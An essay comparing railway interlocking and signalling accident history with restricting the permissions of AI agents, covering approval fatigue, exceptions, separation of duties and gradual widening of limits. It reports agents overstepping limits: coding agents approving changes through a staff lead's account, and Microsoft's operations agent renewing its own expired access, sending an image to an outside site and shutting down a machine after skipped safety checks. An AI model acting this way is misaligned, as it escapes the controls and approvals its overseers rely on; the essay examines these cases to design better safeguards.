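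In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked them how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the others, but the difference could be due to chance.

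Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the action, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving a trace in the finished code. A familiar command may need only a glance, but 21% of respondents often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often did so for connections to the internet or outside tools.

Knowing about the danger did not seem to make respondents review actions more closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than others did for six of the seven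 types of action. People who inspected the exact code changes reported fewer for four types, including destructive commands. These figures are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

Wu and colleagues also cite usage records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step beforehand to watching the work and stepping in. Stepping in can stop a long job that is going wrong, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

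The number of prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that 80 involved actions approved automatically. Some users had switched off the prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. These are reports of problems, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

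Prompts that told the user too little played a part in 31 of the 290 reports, including some of those 80. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products showed a raw command like this on a single line. As with the lights at Bad Aibling, the person has to decide without seeing the fact the decision should depend on.

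### Five ways to handle an £80 refund

Suppose the returns agent can refund up to £50, and a customer returns a coat that cost £80. The developer could provide for this in several ways.

A narrow exception could have its own conditions. For example, the agent could have a second refund function, limited to £100, that would work only if the warehouse had recorded the coat's arrival and a member of staff had approved that amount for that order. All other restrictions would stay the same.

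German trains fitted with the European train control system have an exception of this kind. Under DB InfraGO's rules, a driver who uses the override to pass a signal on special authority must run on sight. The override removes one protection, but the train's equipment then enforces a limit of 40 km/h without relying on the driver.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested approvals tied to the exact effect shown to the person. With simulated approvers, the agent completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. Attackers could still do anything the rules allowed without a prompt. Splitting a payment into small pieces worked every time unless the rules also limited the total. The shop would therefore need to limit total refunds per order, or the agent could refund the coat in two payments of £40.

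The same study simulated approvers who became more likely to approve with each successive prompt. When the software prompted them only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The study assumed the strength of the fatigue, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show how cutting prompts can remove the useful ones.

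**A second person.** The shop could require two members of staff to approve the £80. This works only if two different people check it separately. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup whose coding agents worked through staff accounts. The company required somebody other than the author to approve each change to its main code. Over twelve weeks, the only approval for 71 of the 263 changes made under this rule came from an agent using the technical lead's account, according to *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026).

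At Bad Aibling, too, there was no longer a second person to consult. Many of the German rules assumed that each station had its own signaller, and that one would have to consult the other before sending a train on special authority. But one man controlled both stations, and the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung observed that he would have had to exchange these messages with himself. When an AI agent needs an exception, the approval should come through an account or device that no agent can use.

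Permission for the £80 refund could expire after one use or a few minutes. Many approval prompts offer "always allow" instead. That saves the user from further prompts, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that it also silently widens what the agent can do. If a clerk chose "always allow" for the coat, every later refund above £50 could go through without another prompt. Approval should also lapse if the request changes. GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, can cancel an approval when somebody changes the code after the review, but only if the developer has switched on that protection.

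The software could allow the refund and log who approved it and why. Logging hardly slows the work, but it stops an improper refund only if fear of discovery deters the person approving it. The log also has to be reliable. At Bad Aibling, the equipment counted each use of the substitute signal, but the signaller wrote down the times and reasons by hand. He made the entries for the accident afterwards, from memory, with a manager present. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

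The shop could allow no exceptions and have the agent pass the customer to a member of staff, who makes the refund with the shop's ordinary software. The agent's limit then never changes, and nobody is worn down by repeated prompts to approve exceptions. This is the best choice when a wrong action would do serious harm and the cases are few enough to handle by hand, provided the agent can safely stop there. It is less reliable if staff can edit the limit themselves, because a long queue before Christmas would put the same pressure on them as a race day did on a signaller.

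For the coat, handing over the case is probably enough. If the shop sells many coats, the narrow function is better, with a log and a permission that expires after one refund. A second approver would be excessive for an £80 refund but reasonable for one of £8,000.

### How to tell that exceptions have become routine

The Bad Aibling investigators checked whether using the substitute signal had become a habit. The signal box's records showed 12 uses in the three months up to and including the accident. Two were for the eastbound train that morning, and two others on the same stretch followed a train's breakdown. The rest also had plausible explanations, so the investigators concluded that staff had been using the signal as intended.

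A low count therefore doesn't show that each use is sound. People also get little practice at rare exceptions, so an analysis by the Technical University of Braunschweig for the investigation recommended regular training on substitute signals under realistic conditions.

A high or rising number of exceptions is still a warning, especially if the same reason recurs. A developer can track exceptions per thousand tasks and sort them by reason, approver and time taken to decide. A clerk who approves 40 refunds in two minutes is not checking the warehouse records.

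The share of requests approved is harder to interpret. A rate of 98% may mean nearly all the requests were good, or that the approver agrees to everything. To tell which, the developer can occasionally insert a test request that should be refused, such as a refund to an account not connected to the order, and make sure approving it moves no money. If staff approve 6 of 20 such requests, they are probably also approving a substantial share of the real requests that should be refused.

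Another sign is that people stop expecting the normal protection. Rapier reported that some remote stations did without their fixed signals, and that the signals were likely to go unobserved when they were needed. A clerk used to approving every prompt may likewise overlook the one that shows a mismatch in the payee's name.

Frequent exceptions also create pressure to make exceptions easier to get. Pachl describes complaints that the German railway's fallback procedures were too cautious and delayed trains. He answers that if procedures meant for rare cases noticeably affect punctuality, there are too many faults, and the railway should repair its equipment rather than relax the precautions. Likewise, if a tenth of a shop's returns need a refund above £50, the limit is probably too low, and the developer should raise it through the same checks as any other permanent change.

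## Changing the system without losing the restriction

A permanent change to a restriction is riskier than a single exception because a mistake in it affects every later train or task. In three British cases between 1988 and 2017, engineers who were improving a railway unintentionally left trains without protection that the signalling should have given them.

### Clapham Junction and the separation of designers from testers

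On 12 December 1988, a loose wire gave a driver near Clapham Junction in south London a false clear signal. The resulting collision killed 35 people and injured 484 (Tickner, 2019, *Collision at London Waterloo and loss of corporate memory*). The wire had become redundant during signalling renewal work, but staff left it uninsulated near working circuits. It eventually touched one of them and put current where there should have been none.

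The public inquiry, chaired by Anthony Hidden, led British railways to change how they alter signalling. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) describes the procedure that resulted:

- One designer or team prepares the control tables and wiring diagrams, and another checks them.
- Installers fit the wires shown on the diagrams.
- Verification testers compare the installed wires with the diagrams by eye.
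- Functional testers check that the circuits work electrically as the diagrams require.
- Principles testers use their knowledge of signalling to check that the result is safe.

Each kind of testing needs a different person or team, and nobody may test work that they designed or installed. The separation is useful because the tests find different mistakes. If a designer draws a dangerous circuit and an installer builds it as drawn, the circuit will pass the first two kinds of testing, but a principles tester may find the danger.

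Hidden also recommended an independent wire count. Someone who did not do the work counts the wires on every terminal that the change affected and compares the number with the drawings. If a forgotten wire is still attached to a terminal, the count is one higher than the drawings show. The check depends on drawings that show every wire, including temporary ones.

### Cardiff East, 2016

Over Christmas 2016, Network Rail was changing the tracks and signalling around Cardiff Central station. The new layout made eight sets of points redundant. Engineers planned to remove them later, and until then the points had to be locked in position. RAIB's *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* (2017) explains that the engineers secured only six. The other two could still move, and the new signalling did not detect their position.

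At 08:37 on 29 December, a driver leaving platform 7 noticed that the points ahead lay the wrong way and stopped just short of them. The points would have sent the train onto a line that carried traffic in both directions. Another train used that line about three minutes later. The new equipment located trains by counting axles and would not immediately have shown that this train was in the wrong place.

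The project had no single document listing all the points that needed securing. A senior engineer thought the tester in charge had too much to do, and relieved him of checking the points without giving the job to anyone else. The tester then signed a certificate that all the points were secure because the construction manager, who had been involved in the work, told him so. The project had also cancelled the trains that should have tested the new routes before passenger services began.

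Even if the new interlocking was correct, it gave no protection here, because the forgotten points were no longer part of the layout it controlled.

### Waterloo, 2017

The failure at London Waterloo on 15 August 2017 was inside the interlocking. Platforms 1 to 10 were closed for a project to increase the station's capacity. Outside platform 11, a set of points numbered 1524 had three pairs of movable rail ends, A, B and C, that were meant to move together. Each pair had detectors that passed current to relays in the station's relay room only when the rails were locked in position. The interlocking would clear a signal over the points only if the relays showed all three pairs in place.

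The testers had a desk with switches that imitated the detectors, so they could test the interlocking without moving real points. In August 2016, installers connected the desk to the interlocking with 664 wires, which stayed attached while trains were running. It worked correctly until June 2017, when engineers replaced a trackside cabinet and separated the detection circuits. The new arrangement was safe, but the desk now reached only the A/B relay.

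On 13 August, a principles tester noticed that the desk no longer imitated the C rails and asked a functional tester to solve the problem. The functional tester thought the circuits had merely moved to other terminals, and his solution was four extra wires that joined them again. He probably fitted the wires himself, although he said an installer did it. The desk then worked, but the real detectors now fed both relays too:

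| Period | What made the A/B relay show the points in position | What made the C relay show the points in position |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2017 | A, B and C all in position | A, B and C all in position |
| After the June change | A and B in position | C in position |
| With the extra wires | A and B in position, or C in position | A and B in position, or C in position |

The wires were still there when trains returned the next morning. They caused no trouble that day because all three pairs were in the normal position, so the relays happened to be right.

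That night, testers at the signalling centre twice set the points to reverse and back. The C rails were clamped because an engineering train was standing on them, but A and B were free to move. When A and B started back towards normal, current from the C detector passed through the extra wires and operated the A/B relay. The equipment then cut the power to the A and B motor as if they had arrived, leaving the A rails about halfway across.

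Two trains then entered the station over the A rails. Their wheels pushed the rails aside, and nobody noticed. At 05:41, a passenger train left platform 11 on a green signal. Its driver saw that the rails were in the wrong position and braked, but the train hit the engineering train at 13 mph. There were no reported injuries.

It took more than one mistake to cause the accident. The test plan required staff to clamp all three pairs of rails and disconnect their motors. The tester in charge assumed that the people who managed the track closure would do it, but nobody had asked them to. The interlocking drawings did not show the 664 test wires, so the designers who separated the circuits had no reminder that the desk needed to change too. A year earlier, Network Rail's project engineer had asked why no process kept the two designs compatible, but he accepted an assurance that the tester in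 charge was managing the wiring.

The functional tester also had safe ways to solve his problem. He could have used test straps, which are numbered wires that testers sign out and must remove before trains run. He didn't, because he wanted the solution to last beyond his shift. For a longer-lasting change, he should have reported the fault so that designers could draw up a modification and have it checked. He made no record of the wires he added because he expected somebody to remove them with the rest of the test desk.

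The project had a tight timetable, but Tickner, one of RAIB's inspectors, reported no evidence that contract pressure had led to corner-cutting or that the team was tired. The functional tester said he felt some pressure to let his colleague carry on testing, but thought it had affected only whether he labelled the wires. He had copied a solution that another tester had used on a different set of points. It was safe there because those points were closed to trains, and the other tester had recorded the wires for removal.

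### Why the lessons of Clapham faded

RAIB concluded that the procedures introduced after Clapham would have prevented both later cases if people had followed them. It was concerned that the industry was forgetting the reasons for those procedures as people who remembered the accident retired. In RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo, 15 August 2017* (2018), the Chief Inspector said that people follow a standard more naturally when they understand its purpose.

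The staff at Cardiff and Waterloo cared about safety. Hidden's inquiry had found the same of the staff involved at Clapham, who spoke sincerely about safety but tolerated working practices that were "positively dangerous".

By 2022, Network Rail had produced online training about the attitudes and judgement that signalling work needs, and it reported fewer incidents caused by people ignoring procedures. According to Stewart (2022), the rail regulator accepted that Network Rail had carried out RAIB's recommendation. But one supplier had taken 33 months to return its drawings of finished work, and another had taken more than five years. A further irregularity in a signalling design came to light at Wilton Junction in late 2021, although this time the person responsible reported himself.

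We can't estimate from these cases how often alterations go wrong, since nobody investigates the ones that go well. They do show that although an interlocking stops a signaller who makes a mistake in normal use, engineers can change the mechanism itself during an alteration. The main protection then is a set of procedures that people may or may not follow.

The same weakness had much worse results in Balasore district, India, on 2 June 2023. An express received a green signal for the main line at Bahanaga Bazar station, but the points were set for a side track where a goods train stood. The express hit the goods train, and another passenger train was caught in the wreckage. More than 290 people died. India's Commissioner of Railway Safety, who held the official inquiry, attributed the accident to errors in altering the signalling circuits, some made during earlier work and others while replacing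 a level-crossing barrier.

### The economic argument for freer agents

Developers of AI agents may also have reason to alter a restriction because a competitor could do better without it. Gwern Branwen gave a well-known version of this argument in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A company whose AI system acts by itself can work faster and more cheaply than one whose system only gives advice, because it doesn't have to pay or wait for someone to read the advice and carry it out. Branwen added that a system that chooses its own actions can also learn better, for example by deciding which information to look for next. Even a company that prefers an advisory system may therefore have to give it up or lose business.

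Google's data-centre cooling followed this path, from a system that only made recommendations to one that controlled the equipment directly.

The figures companies publish for their agents add to the pressure. Microsoft reported that its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, had cut the time to contain problems in one service from an average of 40.5 hours to 3 minutes. A manager who reads that will not want an agent that waits for permission. But FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, points out that Microsoft did not say whether the two figures covered the same kinds of problem. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that the agent had "mitigated" more than 35,000 incidents and saved 20,000 hours of work. In April, without explaining either change, it said the agent had handled the same number "autonomously"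 and saved 50,000 hours.

One reply to this argument is that freedom to act without waiting for a person is different from freedom to choose among many actions, and an agent can have the first without the second. Google's second cooling system carried out its own decisions within a narrow range. The returns agent can likewise make a £30 refund in seconds without access to a general command line.

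A restriction can also make an agent better at its job, as Soteria did on the airline and retail tasks. This argument is strongest for repetitive jobs, where a developer can predict which actions the agent will need. It is weaker for varied work such as the Toolathlon tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer with Soteria than without it.

The argument also leaves out losses from accidents, which may cancel the savings. Competition discourages carelessness only if the company that runs the agent bears those losses. If its customers or strangers bear them, a careless company can undercut a careful one. A law that applies to every company removes that advantage, as the 1889 Act did when it let the Board of Trade impose interlocking on any passenger railway.

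### Replacing sixteen tools with a command line

In December 2025, the software company Vercel described removing most of the tools from d0, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. Qu's *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools* lists 17 tools in the old version, including ones for finding tables, planning a database query and checking its grammar. Vercel had built the tools because it expected the model to get lost in the database or invent table names. Its staff then spent more time maintaining them than improving the agent.

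The new version kept the tool that runs database queries and replaced the other 16 with a general command line. The agent uses it to search and read the files that document the database, much as a human analyst would. Vercel compared the two versions on five questions:

| Measure | 17 tools | Command line and query tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
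| Average tokens (fragments of text processed) | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Average steps | about 12 | about 7 |

ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) cautions that five questions are too few to establish reliability. An agent that answers 80% of questions correctly would get all five right about a third of the time. The old version's reported average of 12 steps is also puzzling. In its worst case, that version took 100 steps and failed. If that was one of the five questions, it alone would bring the average to at least 20. ZenML also suggests that a newer model might explain some of the improvement, but Qu's code specifies the same model for both versions.

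The time saving is large enough that some of it is probably real. Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* also reports that a similar change to an agent that summarises sales calls cut its cost per call from about $1.00 to $0.25.

A command line usually gives an agent an enormous action space, but this one ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where Vercel had put copies of the documentation. The agent could delete those copies without harming the originals, and it had read-only access to the company's data. Removing the old tools reduced safety only a little, because they had mainly guided the model towards correct answers and had done little to prevent hazards. The remaining danger is that the agent could send private data elsewhere if the sandbox can reach the internet.

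The same change can make an agent worse at other jobs. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026), the software company Braintrust compared three agents on questions about issues and code changes on GitHub. Some questions required only a simple count, while others required matching a bug report with a later attempt to fix it.

| Agent's tools | Correct | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 100% | $0.51 | 45 seconds |
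| Searching and reading files | 63.0% | $3.89 | 126 seconds |
| General command line | 52.7% | $3.34 | 401 seconds |

Some of the difference came from faults in the test. The command-line software was slow at handling 68,000 files, and five of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. The gap narrowed considerably once Braintrust and Vercel fixed these problems. An agent with both a database and a command line was then the most reliable, because it checked its query results against the files. However, it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with only a database.

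So a general tool helps when the agent has to explore, and a narrow one helps when the data is orderly and the question is precise. A developer thinking of replacing narrow tools should first find out which of them prevent a hazard and which only help the model think. Vercel's results are a reason to remove tools that only help the model think, but they aren't evidence for or against removing a £50 limit on refunds.

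Developers can also reduce the clutter of tools without giving the agent a command line. GitHub's coding assistant compares each request with descriptions of all the available tools and offers the model the most relevant ones first. Vercel has since put more limits around its agents. In August 2026, it released a service that gives agents short-lived access to more than 100 outside services, and another that can require human approval when a program written by an agent affects a real application (Vercel, 2026).

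### Microsoft's year with an operations agent

Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, argue for this combination in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), their account of a year running Azure SRE Agent. They accept that an agent needs considerable freedom to be useful. They write that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system "one click at a time".

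Four incidents, none involving an attacker, led to changes in the design. In an early test, the agent's temporary access to a service expired, so it found a way to get new access and stored it for later. Another time, it could not read an image, so it sent the image to an outside website that could. It also found a customer's secret during an investigation and saved it to its memory with a note never to use it. Finally, it had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar case that had turned out well and shut the machine down anyway.

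Microsoft responded with four kinds of limit outside the agent's control. The agent's code now runs in a separate virtual machine, where it can install programs and change files freely. That machine can make outside connections only if a rule permits them, and the agent can't change the rules.

The machine also contains no real passwords or access keys. When a tool needs to log in, it receives a substitute that works for one tool call, one destination and one operation. Software at the boundary replaces the substitute with a real key as the request leaves, so the agent has nothing it can use to log in again after the call.

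A third limit is on changes to live systems. When the account was written, the agent could read freely, needed human approval for every change, and could not delete anything. Microsoft was building a separate guard to let low-risk changes through without approval. Its decision depends on the operation, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. The guard should block the shutdown of a virtual machine if a safety check is missing.

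Finally, the agent's tools, data and permissions for each request depend on who made it. Otherwise, someone with few permissions could get the agent to do things they are not allowed to do themselves.

Despite the account's title, this still restricts the agent's actions. It moves the boundary from the list of tools to the effects those tools can have outside the virtual machine. A command inside the machine needs no individual approval, just as a railway doesn't control how a driver moves around the cab. The limits on connections and keys are fixed rules, like those of an interlocking. The planned guard is less like an interlocking because it scores risk, and Microsoft describes it as the least settled part of the design. If its scores are wrong, dangerous changes that now need a person's approval will go through without that approval.

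The account gives no figures for harmful actions before and after the redesign, so the evidence that it worked is the engineers' own judgement. They acknowledge gaps. In one case, the system blocked an action through one tool, but the agent could still perform it by another route. In another, an outside tool server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it, and the connection standard had no way to detect the change.

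Microsoft also tells customers to start the agent in a mode where they approve its proposals, and to switch to autonomous mode when they are "confident in the pattern". According to the documentation, the agent can run any command available in Azure's command-line tool. A customer who follows this advice gives the agent more freedom because of its past successes, but a day of trains running safely over the wrongly wired points at Waterloo would also have looked like a success.

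### Who may widen the table

For an agent, the railway's separation of duties means that the person who wants a wider permission should not also write the rule, test it and approve it. In a small company, one person may have to do two of these jobs, but someone else should at least do the testing. The agent should have no part in the approval, even through a borrowed staff account. It also shouldn't be able to edit the rules, the software that enforces them or the record of approvals.

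Permission to approve a change should also have limits. In Azure SRE Agent, only an administrator can grant the agent temporary permissions, and the result names that administrator. Microsoft explains that the command still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary permission, so administrators can't give the agent authority they don't have.

Removing permissions from the table can be much quicker than adding them, since a removal rarely creates a new way to do harm. The exception is when an agent is in the middle of a task it can't safely leave unfinished.

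### What to prove again after a change

A change to the system can invalidate an old proof even if it alters none of the rules the proof covered. Suppose a developer has shown that the returns agent can't send a customer's address to an outsider, because none of its three functions sends messages. The shop then adds an email tool. The rule for looking up orders is unchanged and still correct, but the agent can now read an address and email it to a stranger.

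The developer should therefore check every excluded hazard against the whole new table. For formal rules, this usually takes less work than finding out which proofs the change has affected. SafeCap checked its largest published project, with 190 routes, in under five minutes.

Tests that use a model cost more, but repeating all 207 of He and colleagues' tasks once would cost only about $130 at the prices they recorded for Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria. The developer should run ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because a repaired rule may block useful work. Replacing the model doesn't affect a proof about which calls the checker permits, but it can change how often the agent finishes a task and which permitted actions it chooses.

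An agent's developer also needs an equivalent of the wire count. Somebody who did not make the change should list every tool, account and access key the agent can use, then compare the list with the approved table. This would reveal the equivalent of Cardiff's forgotten points, such as an old payment account that still works although the new software no longer refers to it. Temporary tools belong in the table too, because the count can miss a tool recorded only in a test engineer's notes, much as Waterloo's test wires were missing from the interlocking drawings.

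To guard against tools that change after approval, the checker can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and inputs. If the fingerprint changes, the checker refuses the tool until somebody reviews it. This check won't detect a tool that keeps the same description but behaves differently, so the account behind the tool should also have as few permissions as possible.

### Temporary permissions that end by themselves

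The Waterloo wires and the access the agent renewed for itself were both meant to be temporary, but stayed in place after they were needed. The tester relied on somebody remembering to remove the wires. A software permission can end by itself. In Microsoft's design, for example, each key works for a single request.

But an expiry time can also tempt people, or an agent, to bypass it. The tester rejected the registered straps because he would have had to remove them at the end of his shift. Microsoft's agent obtained its own access after the official access ran out. So a temporary permission needs an easy, official way to renew it, and the agent must not be able to create a replacement. Somebody with the authority to grant a renewal should have to give a current reason each time. If staff renew the same permission every week, they should propose it as a permanent change and put it through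 the full set of checks.

### Measuring gradual widening

A restriction can also weaken through a series of changes that each look reasonable. If a shop raises the £50 refund limit by 20% six times, the limit reaches £149. Reviewers who compare each new version only with the previous one will see six small changes, so they should also compare each new version with the table that the original safety argument covered.

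Several measurements can show widening:

- the number of services, accounts and kinds of record the agent can change
- the largest payment it can make in one call, and in one day
- the share of its calls that go through a command line or another general tool
- the number of temporary permissions past their intended end date
- the number of permissions the agent hasn't used for three months

Counting tools would be a misleading way to measure how restricted an agent is. When Vercel cut its agent's tools from 17 to two, the agent could run far more commands.

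A more direct measure is to keep a collection of harmful calls and sequences that the original table blocked, and submit them to the current checker every month with the real tools disconnected. If the current table blocks only 188 of the original 200, the developer can look at the other 12 and decide whether anybody meant to allow them. The collection has to grow when the agent gets new tools, because the old examples can't test the new actions. The original 200 should stay unchanged so that results from different years remain comparable.

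## Judging how far the railway record applies to AI agents

Railway interlocking is a good model for AI agents only if it prevented accidents and did so for reasons that also apply to agents. Accident statistics are weaker evidence that it prevented accidents than its reputation suggests.

### Accident figures as interlocking spread

The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856, the year of Saxby's patent, records 281 deaths and 394 injuries in Great Britain and Ireland. Of the dead, only 27 were passengers, 142 worked for the railways or their contractors, and 112 were neither. A device that saved every passenger and nobody else would have cut deaths by about a tenth.

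Interlocking was spreading fast by the 1870s. The Standard's *Railway Accidents*, a newspaper summary of the Board's report for 1876, shows accidents falling from 241 in 1873 to 149 in 1876, a drop of 38%. But deaths from causes beyond the victims' control rose from 17 in 1875 to 38 in 1876, and with numbers this small, one bad collision can reverse the trend.

The same summary shows why it is hard to say what interlocking contributed. In 1876 the inspectors investigated 49 accidents at stations and sidings, and for most of them they listed more than one cause:

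| Cause | Accidents |
|---|---|
| Mistakes or negligence by staff | 41 |
| Poorly arranged signals or points, or missing locking | 17 |
| No block working, or a poor system for keeping trains apart | 16 |
| Too few lines or sidings | 16 |
| Weak brakes | 15 |
| Poor or badly enforced rules | 7 |
| Too few staff, or hours too long | 3 |
| Fog | 2 |

That makes 117 causes for 49 accidents. If a signaller set the wrong points for a train with weak brakes, either locking or better brakes might have prevented the collision, so its prevention could be credited to both. By the inspectors' classification, interlocking could have prevented at most 17 of the 49. Interlocking and block working together could have prevented between 17 and 33, depending on how far the two groups overlapped. Rapier's guess that the pair would prevent more than half of accidents is within that range.

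Later figures don't separate the effects either, because the 1889 Act covered block working, interlocking and continuous brakes together. Byles (1910), in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling*, says the Board gave companies two years from its orders to comply. After that, hardly any passenger railways with block working and continuous brakes lacked interlocking, so there was little to compare.

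Interlocking also let railways run more trains. In the early 1870s, two men at London's Cannon Street station handled about 650 trains a day from a frame of nearly 70 levers. Captain Tyler, who headed the Board's railway inspectors, doubted that signallers there could have worked "for one hour without accident" if the levers had not been interlocked. No sensible company would have run that many trains without interlocking, so the station has no earlier accident figure for comparison. A railway that makes each movement safer and then runs more trains may have as many accidents as before.

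Collisions where one railway crosses another on the level come closer to isolating the effect of interlocking, which deals directly with conflicting movements there. From 1874 to 1878 the American journal *Railroad Gazette* recorded 79 of these collisions in America, and Britain had four. British companies usually interlocked the crossings, while American ones usually relied on a rule that every train stop first. But America had many more crossings, and neither count includes the number of trains that used them. Interlocking probably explains some of the difference, but we can't say how much.

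Modern railways are far safer. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, found that 2019 was the twelfth year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. Using data back to 1967, Evans estimated that such accidents now happen about once every six years on average. These figures reflect the whole railway, including its automatic brakes, track and training as well as its interlocking.

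The effect of restrictions is easier to study in agents than on railways. He et al. ran the same 207 tasks with and without their restrictions, but no railway could rerun a day's traffic without interlocking to compare the results.

### What official inquiries credited to interlocking

Before interlocking, inspectors had to rely on rules. In a report on an accident in 1856, Lieutenant-Colonel George Wynne wrote that every well-regulated line required someone to hold facing points in place while a train passed. He warned that a company that failed to enforce the rule would bear a serious responsibility if the points then caused an accident.

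In his report on the accidents of 1870, Tyler said that interlocking was already of "enormous value" in preventing accidents. He thought that if the equipment was well made and well maintained, a signaller could cause an accident by mistake only by clearing the signal, putting it back as the train approached, and then moving the points. One of that year's accidents had happened this way. The Midland Railway had taken a different view of the equipment in 1866, when it formally protested at having to install interlocking on new lines and refused responsibility for the results.

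Some of the doubts about interlocking were reasonable. After an express crashed at Wigan in 1873, opponents tended to blame the new system. Byles concedes that bringing the levers together had introduced new dangers, which engineers then dealt with by adding facing point locks.

In *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, Rapier argued that block working and interlocking hardly needed further proof, because the main English railways had already adopted them on their busiest lines. The adoption shows that experienced managers believed in the equipment, but they could have been wrong about how much each part helped.

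The fullest American inquiry of the period had the same difficulty, and gave no separate figure for the accidents that interlocking had prevented. In 1906 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission (1907), the federal railroad regulator, to investigate block signals, which by then covered 48,743 miles of line. The Commission called block signals and interlocking "twin safety devices". It credited interlocking with preventing conflicting signals at junctions and crossings, and with keeping a signal at danger until the points were safe. It considered the block system incomplete where points were not interlocked, because safety there still depended on rules and on the driver's lookout.

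The Interstate Commerce Commission asked companies how much block signals had reduced collisions, but few could answer. One said that its collision costs had fallen by 45% between 1896 and 1906, although its traffic had grown. Others said their records were incomplete, and the Commission suspected that some were hiding how often they let trains into occupied sections. The Commission refused to calculate how many deaths automatic signals had prevented, because conditions on nearly every railroad kept changing and nobody could know how many people would have died without the signals.

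The Commission listed 160 serious collisions over two years, with 507 deaths. Signallers were at fault in all 13 collisions on lines where they worked the block signals, and drivers were at fault in all 7 on lines with automatic signals. The Commission took this as a sign that having a signaller nearby kept drivers alert. Another explanation is that automatic signals removed the signallers' mistakes and left only the drivers'. The automatic system had about three times as many of these collisions per mile of line, but companies mostly used it on their busiest lines, so the comparison is not fair.

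The Commission also compared railway workers' deaths in the two countries. For 1904, its figures work out as follows:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Train-miles | 975 million | 397 million |
| Workers killed in collisions | 464 | Not given separately |
| Workers killed in derailments | 285 | Not given separately |
| Workers killed in both | 749 | 7 |
| Deaths per 100 million train-miles | 76.8 | 1.8 |

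The American rate was about 44 times the British one. The Commission pointed out that nearly all British trains ran under the absolute block system. But block signals do little to prevent derailments, and the American death rate from derailments alone was at least 16 times the British rate, so other differences, probably including the track, must have mattered a great deal. The Commission also thought that British signallers were much better trained. The average British signaller had five to 25 years' experience, while the American was usually a young man taught by another signaller for six months to two years.

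The best evidence for interlocking is the mechanism itself, because anyone can examine a frame and confirm that lever 3 will not move while lever 1 is reversed. The accident figures are consistent with a large benefit, but they don't provide a percentage that a developer could apply to agents.

### Software that requests routes

Automatic route setting, in which software does the signaller's routine work, is the closest thing on a railway to a confined agent. It depends on separating the choice of a route from the check that the route is safe, a separation that is older than computers. *A long engagement* (Gwynne, 2021) describes a signal box that opened at Thirsk, in northern England, in 1933. A signaller there could turn one switch on a panel, and relays would move 14 sets of points and a signal within six seconds. The signaller chose the train's route, which the interlocking allowed only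 once it was safe.

Once routes could be requested electrically, software could make the requests too. It also needed each train's identity and location, which a computer at Leeds began passing along automatically in 1967. British Rail introduced automatic route setting in the 1980s. The software follows each train, looks up its path in the timetable, and requests the next route shortly before the train needs it. If two trains need the same track, it estimates the delays and chooses which goes first. The interlocking treats the software's requests exactly like a signaller's and can refuse any of them. When disruption makes the timetable unreliable, the signaller can switch the software off for part of the area and set routes by hand.

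The three-lever junction described earlier shows how little the safety of this arrangement depends on good choices. If software pulled its levers at random, the locking would block half of the attempts in the long run, and the junction would never enter any of its four forbidden settings, though the trains would get nowhere useful. The software would also sometimes return a signal to danger in front of a train and then try to move the points, so the junction would need approach locking and route locking as well.

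Automatic route setting has worked on busy British lines for decades, including throughout the twelve years without a fatal collision. This record is better evidence that the interlockings work than that the software chooses routes well. If the software puts a slow goods train in front of an express, the express is late. If it sends an electric train onto a line without overhead wires, the train stops and blocks the line. The interlocking permits both, because neither brings trains into conflict.

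Railways have since tried machine learning for the same job. The Swiss, German and French national railways supported the Flatland competitions, in which software directs trains around a simulated network. The winning team in 2020 planned paths with search methods rather than machine learning. On Stuttgart's suburban lines, Deutsche Bahn has used AI software to advise its dispatchers on changes, while conventional interlockings still determine whether each route is safe.

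A learning dispatcher above an interlocking can still cause trouble. If its developers reward it only for average punctuality, it may learn to hold one unimportant train for hours. It may also combine requests in ways no signaller would try. Busard and colleagues warned that manual checks of an interlocking's data are worst at finding errors that appear only when several commands overlap. A learning system's unusual requests might expose such an error in its first week, even if decades of ordinary requests never had.

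### Testing the differences between trains and agents

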